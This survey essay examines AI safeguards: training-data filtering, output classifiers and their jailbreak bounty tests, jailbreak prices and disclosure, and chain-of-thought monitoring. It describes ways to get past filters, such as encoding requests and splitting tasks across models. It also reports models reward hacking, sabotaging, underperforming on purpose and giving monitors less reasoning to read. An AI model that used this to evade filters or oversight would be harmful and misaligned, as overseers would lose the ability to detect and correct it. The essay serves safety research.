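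An attacker may also need more expertise to restore missing knowledge than to undo suppression. Ten harmless examples can undo suppression, so the attacker doesn't have to know anything about the subject. To restore missing knowledge, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. The training may take little computing power, but a novice who wanted the model's help because they didn't understand the subject may not know what to collect.

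### Supplying what is missing

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave their models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at using the supplied text, so the two measures complemented each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

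In 2025 the team played down this problem, arguing that anyone able to find the right text could read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has changed his mind and worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He says he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. Someone with the right papers might similarly benefit from a model that can plan and troubleshoot, even if the papers weren't in its training data. Filtering therefore differs from deleting a password from a computer, because copies of the papers remain in libraries.

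A capable model might also infer dangerous knowledge that its developers removed from its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had named the city. Dangerous procedures are much harder to infer than a city's location, and the filtered models in these studies were too weak to test this possibility properly. But a reader of O'Brien's post argued that the abilities a model would need to reconstruct dangerous knowledge also make it useful, so developers can't simply remove them.

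Dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, is hard to separate out. The word "virus", for example, may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the sentence. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, 56 percent of the documents it flags are harmless. A stricter filter removes useful science, while a more lenient one leaves in material that a large model may learn from even if it appears only rarely. Testing a filter on artificial documents can also mislead. The classifier that Chen and colleagues found most accurate in such tests made the results slightly worse when they used it as a second check on real training data.

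### When the developer no longer controls the model

This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can delete the filters around it, retrain it in private and connect it to any source of information. The answers to the six questions are quite different for suppression and removal.

| Question | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fails once attackers know that the knowledge is still there and can retrain the model | Knowing the method doesn't supply the missing knowledge |
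| Effort | As little as ten harmless examples | Relevant material, some skill and, in the protein tests, less than $80 of computing |
| Target | Blocks access to the knowledge | Takes away the knowledge but not the ability to use it when someone supplies it |
| Independence | Light retraining defeats it and refusals alike | Fails for different reasons than refusals do |
| Reach | Already inadequate for open-weight models | Likely to weaken as models get better at research and inference |
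| Visibility | Nobody sees a private copy being retrained | The same, though a company can watch what users supply to a model on its own servers |

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover what filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for one of their protein tasks, but even there, restoring the largest model took very little retraining, so size alone won't make filtering secure.

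Filtering dangerous material out of training data is most needed for open-weight models, because few other safeguards still work after someone downloads the model. It stops people who can't assemble the missing material themselves. Filtering may protect a model on a company's servers better, since attackers can't retrain that model freely and the company can screen what they give it. The company could also let only approved scientists use a database of the missing knowledge.

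## Output filters: does a higher price of attack count?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use an output filter to block a harmful answer when the model fails to refuse. Filters don't stop every attacker, and the companies that use them don't claim they do. The argument for filters is that they make a successful attack so difficult or expensive that most people can't get dangerous help. Whether that counts as progress depends on who can still carry out the attack and on whether another model would give the same help for less effort or money.

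### How a filter works beside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from two classifiers, both adapted language models. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model generates it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can still read the answer as it appears, because the second classifier doesn't need the complete text.

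The system is named after its constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which subjects are restricted and which are harmless. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the developers train the classifiers on these examples and on reworded, translated and disguised versions of them. When the developers learn of a new danger, they can add a rule, generate more examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model, which makes a filter much quicker to repair than refusal training.

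Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, and since nearly all users are innocent, even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose a company handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its filter catches 95 of the 100. If the filter also blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless exchanges, it wrongly stops about 500 a day, or about five for every attack it catches. At 0.4 percent, that rises to about 4,000 a day, or about 42 for every attack it catches. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both sides of this trade-off, so a model can't do well just by refusing a lot.

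Some companies accept many false alarms in areas that matter little to their business. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, gives an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. When he asked Claude Fable 5 about fermenting sake, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model. Few customers need detailed biology, so a company loses little business by being this cautious. It can't be as cautious about hacking, because attack code looks a lot like the ordinary code that customers pay for.

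### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. It told them how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the attackers' 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of that person's reports combined.

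The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product useless. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it blocked 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without filters. But this version had not been tested by human attackers, so the strong result against them and the tolerable refusal rate came from different systems.

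In the same research, most of the protection seems to have come from the filters. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16 percent of the time, and safety training reduced this only to 14 percent. Adding the filter on requests cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the filter on answers cut it to 0.5 percent. The starting rate was low because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very harmful, so these figures are more useful for comparing the safeguards than for estimating the risk from a real attacker.

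A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that attackers had beaten a system of the older design. Four of their methods got answers to every target question that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, after an average of 27 hours of work. One weakness was that the second classifier read answers without the requests that prompted them, and an answer can look harmless out of context. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads requests and answers together, but it cost 50 percent more to run.

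To reduce the cost, the researchers ran a cheap check on everything and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂ and a share *f* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* *c*₂

In the original version, the first-stage check used about a third as much compute as the second-stage check and passed on 10 percent of traffic, so *C* was about 0.43*c*₂. The final version's first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so *c*₁ is close to zero. With 5.5 percent of traffic going to the second stage, *C* falls to about 0.055*c*₂, an eighth of what it was.

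In the table, a serious break is a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing, compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
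| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system saves a great deal of computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks were so rare. If it had been no stronger than the older design, attackers would have been expected to make about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The refusal rate fell from 0.073 to 0.05 percent by Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, a smaller drop than in their comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent.

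Attackers in the reward program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reward program can therefore miss an attack that more skilled people would find, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

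### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues attacked commercial models through the interfaces that customers use, so the prices on their leaderboard reflect the combined effect of refusal training, filters and any monitoring of the model's reasoning. The prices don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five areas. Half of the requests asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason, and half made the harmful purpose clear. To save money, they first tried each combination of techniques on eight requests per area. They tried the promising combinations on 24 more, then ran those that passed both rounds on all 72 to see which were universal.

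The prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages per jailbreak found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower average of $24 for hacking with Grok. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to pay for the failures before it. Timm and colleagues estimate that an efficient attacker would spend $102 to $206 to find a first reliable jailbreak for Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Of Grok's four weak areas, hacking has the lowest average price but the most expensive first jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

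All these prices are low, and the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The number of jailbreaks is probably an underestimate, because the automated graders missed 24 percent of the successes that people recognized and counted only 2 percent of the failures as successes.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the price of more than $14,000 is a statistical limit. If a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations, the researchers are 95 percent confident that finding it in this way would cost at least that much. They give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where they also found nothing, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular safeguard. (The announcement says that Grok gave harmful information in every area, but the detailed results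 include no universal jailbreak for biology.)

The hand-picked combinations that worked well on Grok and Gemini did not work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### From ten minutes to weeks

The cost of sending requests to a model doesn't include the attacker's time, which AISI has used as its own rough measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about that work, reports that AISI's team broke one model in about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, in more than seven hours, which is the 40-fold increase.

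The team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent inventing it. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from having to develop an attack instead of reusing one. That part still has some value, because it means the developer had blocked the publicly known attacks.

Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards and doubts that it comes from models getting smarter. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Protection also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Grok and Gemini show the same pattern on FAR.AI's leaderboard. According to Gleave, this is because companies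 started with biology, where dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones, and a new safeguard needs about a year of testing and repair before it works well.

Recent figures suggest the best systems have continued to improve. Gleave says FAR.AI's experts now need weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models. His team and AISI's work differently, so their times don't form a single trend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often one attempt gets a model to help with a weapon. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2 percent. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries at 1.4 percent, or 11 at 6.2 percent. One success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak,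 but these rates are not negligible for anyone who can keep trying.

### Harmful requests that look harmless

Cryptography suggests a limit on filters that better training wouldn't remove. People can encode a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computing. If a filter uses much less computing than the model it protects, an attacker may be able to encode a harmful request that the model can read but the filter can't tell apart from harmless text. The filter then has to let some harmful requests through or block the harmless text that resembles them.

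This argument shows that a filter that uses little compute can't be perfect, but not that ordinary attackers will get past it. The attack also depends on the model agreeing to decode the request, and the model's reasoning or answer may contain readable traces of that request. A probe may avoid part of the problem because it reads the model's activity after the model has decoded the request.

A more practical difficulty is that attackers can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI scores each test conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool. A filter that reads the whole conversation can do the same. But an attacker can spread the parts across different conversations, accounts or companies' models, so that no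 filter receives enough of the task to recognize it.

Splitting a task requires knowing its parts, so it helps experts more than novices. A novice who depends on the model for every step is much less likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, as their best attacker did. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a task would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. They call this calculation illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker who could fill a few gaps from textbooks would do far better.

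### The cheapest model that will do

Attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to break, so if *p*ₘ is the price of breaking model *m*, the price of getting help with a task is

*P*(task) = min *p*ₘ, taken over all the models that can do the task

Suppose both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 could help with some attack. An attacker could get that help from Grok for about $100 to $200, even if Anthropic made Fable a thousand times harder to break. Better filters on the strongest models therefore reduce harm only for tasks that easily broken models can't do.

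Open-weight models, which anyone can run without a filter, make this worse. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts that used a range of tactics to ask for help with cyberattacks. The worst-scoring model, an open-weight one, gave usable offensive help for 44 percent of them. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16 percent, and the best two for less than 1 percent. An attacker whom the best models refuse can therefore get help elsewhere after two or three prompts, on average. Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing an ordinary security question only inconveniences developers, because attackers will use a more permissive model. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

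How much protection remains depends on how far the permissive models lag behind. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For hacking, an excellent filter on the most capable model therefore keeps its newest abilities from most attackers for perhaps half a year. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws with the same model, but its filter may block this work too. According to Gleave, the people investigating the attack on Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help.

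Half a year is less useful in biology because, as Gleave points out, nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. Companies could use the time to speed up vaccine development, but they would still have to run trials and manufacture the doses. This is a reason to want strong protection in every capable model. FAR.AI hopes to achieve that by publishing a minimum standard based on defenses some companies already use.

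### What a price leaves out

Gleave believed for most of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage over defenders in this field. He now thinks it is "defense dominant with the right technologies", at least for stopping models from giving detailed help over many steps. An attacker can fool an image classifier by causing a single mistake, but getting detailed help from a language model requires it to interpret a harmful aim correctly and work toward it for thousands of tokens without triggering any safeguard.

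If a filter had an independent 5 percent chance of catching each of 50 passages in a long answer, only about 8 percent of such answers would get through. The chances aren't independent, though, because a disguise that works on the first passage may work on all of them. Gleave's argument is therefore strongest when the safeguards check different things, such as the request, the model's reasoning and its answer. He says a persistent expert with enough resources can still break any of these models.

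A price also doesn't measure how long the jailbreak will work. A $14,000 method that lasts a year costs about $38 a day. If the developer repairs the weakness within a week, it costs at least $2,000 a day. Quick repairs do most to deter people who need continual help, such as a criminal group that attacks new companies every week. They do less to deter someone who can get everything they need in one afternoon.

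Developers have to hear about a jailbreak before they can fix it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks works badly. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to report one. For jailbreaks involving the most dangerous weapons, both required researchers to join a program and sign an agreement that could prevent them from ever discussing what they found, even with another company whose model had the same weakness. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programs they had for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

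They propose an independent organization that would receive reports, judge how serious they were, tell every affected company and let researchers publish after a fixed delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. The comparison with software is fair for filters, which developers can retrain quickly, but less so for weaknesses that require changing the main model. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

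Companies can also raise the price of an attack by closing the accounts of people who keep setting off the filter. Gleave considers this weak at present, because new accounts are easy to get. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, but he says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the latest model. If a search for a jailbreak takes 10,000 requests and the company closes an account after 100 suspicious ones, the attacker would need 100 accounts and could lose up to $50,000 in deposits, far more than the requests would cost. The company wouldn't have to ask honest customers for identification, though some of them might not be able to afford the deposit.

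Two jailbreaks with the same price can differ greatly in how much they help the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one kind of attack and 49 percent under another. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't count on it. A narrow jailbreak can also matter more than a universal one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for some kinds of hacking.

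In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Such a rating would help a company decide what to repair first. The company would still need to know the price of finding a jailbreak to judge how many people could have found it.

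### Who is still able to pay

For a government or a large criminal group, $14,000 and several weeks of an expert's pay are trivial costs. A higher price is a greater obstacle to smaller groups, although some are learning to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to do so and uses the answers to troubleshoot weapons. Such a group could easily afford the $100 or $200 that a first jailbreak for Grok would cost. It would probably find it much harder to recruit someone who can break the strongest systems, so a lack of skill may stop more attackers than a lack of money.

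On the disclosure question, filters do better than most defenses that rely on obscurity, because Anthropic's attackers knew the design and still had great difficulty. The developer can also replace a classifier after an attack becomes public, though this restores security less reliably than changing a key. Filters do less well on the target question. Checking every answer a model gives is better than blocking particular wordings, but it doesn't affect what other models provide.

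Gleave warns that probes may make a company's defenses fail together, because an attack that changes the model's internal activity could defeat its refusals and the probe at once. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. These results are compatible with Gleave's warning, because a probe can make different mistakes from another filter and still depend on the model it is protecting. The test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so it doesn't show how the combination would do against someone trying to defeat both parts.

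Filters make failed attacks easy to notice because they can record every request they block, but a successful attack leaves no such record, so the developer may learn of it only from a researcher or a victim. Ordinary software errors can also hide failures. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, a bug in the surrounding code let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic discovered this only because one of the attackers' reports looked too successful.

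The price of getting past a filter has to keep rising, because attackers will be willing to spend more as models become more useful to them. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defenses improve. A higher price is progress against people who can't pay it, as long as no cheaper model offers the same help. If even one success by a well-funded attacker would be catastrophic, the developer needs some other reason to believe the model is safe to release.

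## Monitoring: does watching stay informative under training pressure?

Monitoring has a broader purpose than filtering out harmful text. It helps developers find out what a model is doing so that they can block an action, start an investigation or retrain the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well overseers can tell, from its actions and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and how much evidence the system leaves. Training can reduce that evidence even when nobody wants it to.

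### Actions, written reasoning and internal states

An action monitor reads the commands an AI agent runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. An agent can hardly avoid leaving this evidence, since it can't delete a database without issuing a command to do so. But the monitor has to recognize harm from the actions alone. An agent that turns off a security check might be sabotaging a system or repairing it, and when an agent deliberately does badly on a test, the monitor sees only wrong answers.

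Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it can reveal what a model plans to do, and why, before the model does it. This kind of monitoring assumes that the text reflects the thinking that leads to the action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides that assumption into five conditions, one of which is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks. In every failure it found in the literature, at least one condition does not hold.

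A monitor of internal states looks for patterns in the network's activity, so it might detect something the model never writes down. It relies on the assumption that a pattern learned from known examples means the same thing in new situations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this way of checking a model's reasoning as at the research stage, although Anthropic's filters already use a probe for the narrower purpose of detecting harmful exchanges.

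### Why models write down incriminating thoughts

Written reasoning has received the most attention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the leading AI companies, AISI and other organizations, gives two reasons to expect this reasoning to be informative: models tend to think in writing, and they have to do so for hard tasks.

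Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upward through the stack, so the result of a long calculation can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. The model therefore has to use its own text as working memory for tasks that need many consecutive steps. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing.

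Models that write out their reasoning only from habit could stop doing so. Even so, Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often wrote down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack". This evidence exists because developers typically reward these models only for their final answers, so training doesn't directly penalize suspicious thoughts.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

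Suppose a model cheats in 20 percent of its training attempts, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the cheating. Developers who only observe will see flags on 18 percent of attempts. If they know the monitor's catch rate, they can work out that the true cheating rate is 20 percent.

Now suppose that they penalize every flagged attempt. Each round of training halves the kinds of cheating that the monitor catches, relative to honest work. The kinds it misses become one and a half times as common, because unnoticed cheating earns a higher score than honest work. After *n* rounds, honest work, caught cheating and missed cheating occur in the ratio

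80 : 18 × 0.5ⁿ : 2 × 1.5ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Attempts flagged | Attempts with cheating | Share of cheating caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 10.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 59.0% | 0.02% |

After two rounds, the penalty has halved the cheating, which might persuade the developers to continue. After five rounds, cheating is nearly as common as it was at the start, but developers who still trusted the 90 percent figure would estimate the rate at 0.7 percent.

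The outcome depends on what score unnoticed cheating earns. If it earned the same score as honest work, ten rounds of training would reduce cheating from 20 to about 2.5 percent. That would be a real improvement, but the monitor would catch less than 1 percent of the remaining cheating. The outcome also depends on the monitor missing some kinds of cheating more than others, as real monitors usually do. If every act of cheating had the same 10 percent chance of escaping notice, training could not favor the kinds that go unnoticed, and ten rounds would reduce cheating to below 0.2 percent.

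In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers directly rewarded a model's reasoning to make it less informative, and their evaluations detected the decline. Korbak and colleagues warn that milder pressure, such as rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning, might also make the reasoning less faithful. They don't rule out such pressure, because supervising a model's reasoning might improve its behavior enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

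Training puts some pressure on a model's reasoning even when developers never score it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change both. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may also end up favoring, over several training runs, models whose reasoning reveals less.

Such indirect pressure can be much weaker than a penalty in every round. Suppose 20 of every 100 training runs produce a cheating model and the monitor catches 18 of them. If the developer discards each flagged model and trains again the same way until one passes, the chance that the final model cheats is 2 in 82, or about 2.4 percent. The risk is greater if the developer keeps adjusting the training method until the monitor stops flagging models.

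### A monitor is also a model

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) notes that many plans for aligning a powerful system rely on a helper model to train or check it, and that the helper can itself be attacked. FAR.AI researchers had trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, in 97 percent of games, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. If a search could find weaknesses in such a strong player, one could probably find them in a monitor too.

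FAR.AI judged the danger by whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether it had an incentive to. It rated the risk as high when the helper's score is the training reward, because training then selects partly for exploiting the helper. The adversary in this case might be just the training process. FAR.AI rated auditing tools as low to medium risk, since the main system gets no reward for fooling them and can't practice on them.

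Later work supports the warning. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that a retired monitor missed at most 0.5 percent of successful sabotage in AISI's standard tests but up to 23 percent once the researchers prepared the attacks better. But developers can also improve monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that larger models generally made better monitors, and that extra effort by the monitor helped more when it could read the monitored model's reasoning.

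FAR.AI mainly worried that a system would fool its helper. Measurements since then suggest that newer models pose another problem by giving the monitor less to read.

### From reassuring results to a decline

OpenAI's 2025 study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers made one change, such as adding a hint, and asked a monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions and asked the monitor which one the model had used. In the rest, they asked the monitor to predict something they could check, such as whether the model had cheated.

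The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

The results were mostly encouraging. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did little damage to monitorability. A company could also make monitoring easier by replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this takes extra computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions also helped, mainly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying.

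In March 2026, OpenAI reported another encouraging result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning. The leading models followed the instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7 percent of the time and instructions about its final outputs 61.9 percent of the time.

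Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a sharp change from the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Math problems solved half the time without written reasoning, by how long they would take a person | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
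| Monitorability from reasoning alone | Higher | Lower at most lengths |
| Monitorability from actions alone | Lower | Higher |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes writing no reasoning. The gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer texts, but it remained in two environments. Some of the improvement in monitoring actions was real, because Astra's answers mentioned more often that it had used a hint. In other environments, the monitor had misread Sol. AISI measured the 30.9 minutes and warned that this may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also didn't test whether Astra could escape monitoring in practice.

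OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline mainly to greater intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. Astra does use recurrent depth, which processes the same text several times and so lets a model do more without writing. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the number of consecutive steps is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that better abilities explain the whole decline, noting that reinforcement learning had reduced models' control of their reasoning in the March study but increased it in Astra. It also says that Anthropic once accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, so outsiders can't assume that a company's policy against doing so has always worked.

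OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to several stages of development. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to lower monitorability. If that link holds, ordinary progress will weaken this kind of monitoring even at companies that never train against a monitor.

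AISI's results agree. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Fewer flags or less misconduct?

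A good safety record is harder to interpret when a model has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. The number of flags equals the number of misdeeds multiplied by the share the monitor catches. Astra therefore misbehaved about half as often if the monitor caught the same share of both models' misdeeds, but about as often as Sol if it caught 80 percent of Sol's and only 40 percent of Astra's.

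OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra respects restrictions more often, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. The company says alignment is its main protection and monitoring is an additional layer. But part of its evidence for alignment comes from reading Astra's reasoning, so the two don't provide fully independent assurance.

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitoring could create a false sense of security, because a model may do its harmful thinking without writing it down. A model might also write down only the harmless parts of a harmful plan. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives the example of someone plotting a revolution who keeps train times in a notebook, which is useful to the plotter even if the police read it. So even when a task is hard enough that a model has to write down some of its thinking, it may not have to write anything suspicious.

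### What one detection can do

The best argument for monitoring is that it can be valuable even if it misses most misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions and the monitor catches only 10 percent of cases. In a million sessions, the model would misbehave about 100 times and the monitor would catch about ten. If the detections are independent, the chance that it catches none is about 0.003 percent. The monitor would be a poor filter, but it would almost certainly reveal that the model had a problem. All copies of the model share parameters, so one confirmed case gives developers a reason to examine every copy.

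If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent sessions, investigators will have to find the ten real cases among about 1,000 false reports. They may accept that work for a serious threat, especially if a second monitor can sort the reports first.

Written reasoning also helps people reconstruct what happened. Researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models said they had relied heavily on this reasoning to understand what so many agents were doing. Records of actions alone would have shown what the agents did but given much less information about why.

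There is also good evidence that hard tasks leave traces a monitor can detect. OpenAI gave Astra math problems that it needed written reasoning to solve and asked it to work on them secretly while programming. A monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. The monitor was looking for unrelated math, which is easier than finding an unknown plan, but the result is still the kind of evidence that Korbak and colleagues hoped to get from a model's need to reason in writing.

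Monitoring's main strength is therefore visibility, though outsiders have less of it than developers. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. When a monitor misses something, the record also looks the same as if nothing had happened.

### Monitoring a model that knows about it

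Monitoring actions works better than monitoring reasoning alone when a model knows about the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra about a monitor or asked it to avoid detection, monitors that read only its reasoning often became unreliable. Monitors that also read its actions did much better, except at detecting deliberate underperformance. Developers can't rely on keeping a monitor secret, because models may learn about it from their training data.

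To leave no written trace, a model can do only as much reasoning as it can manage without writing. That limit, a rough measure of effort, seems to have risen about eightfold between Sol and Astra. Monitoring written reasoning has useful material to inspect only while complicated plans need written working memory. If companies greatly extended recurrent depth, models could reason at length without writing.

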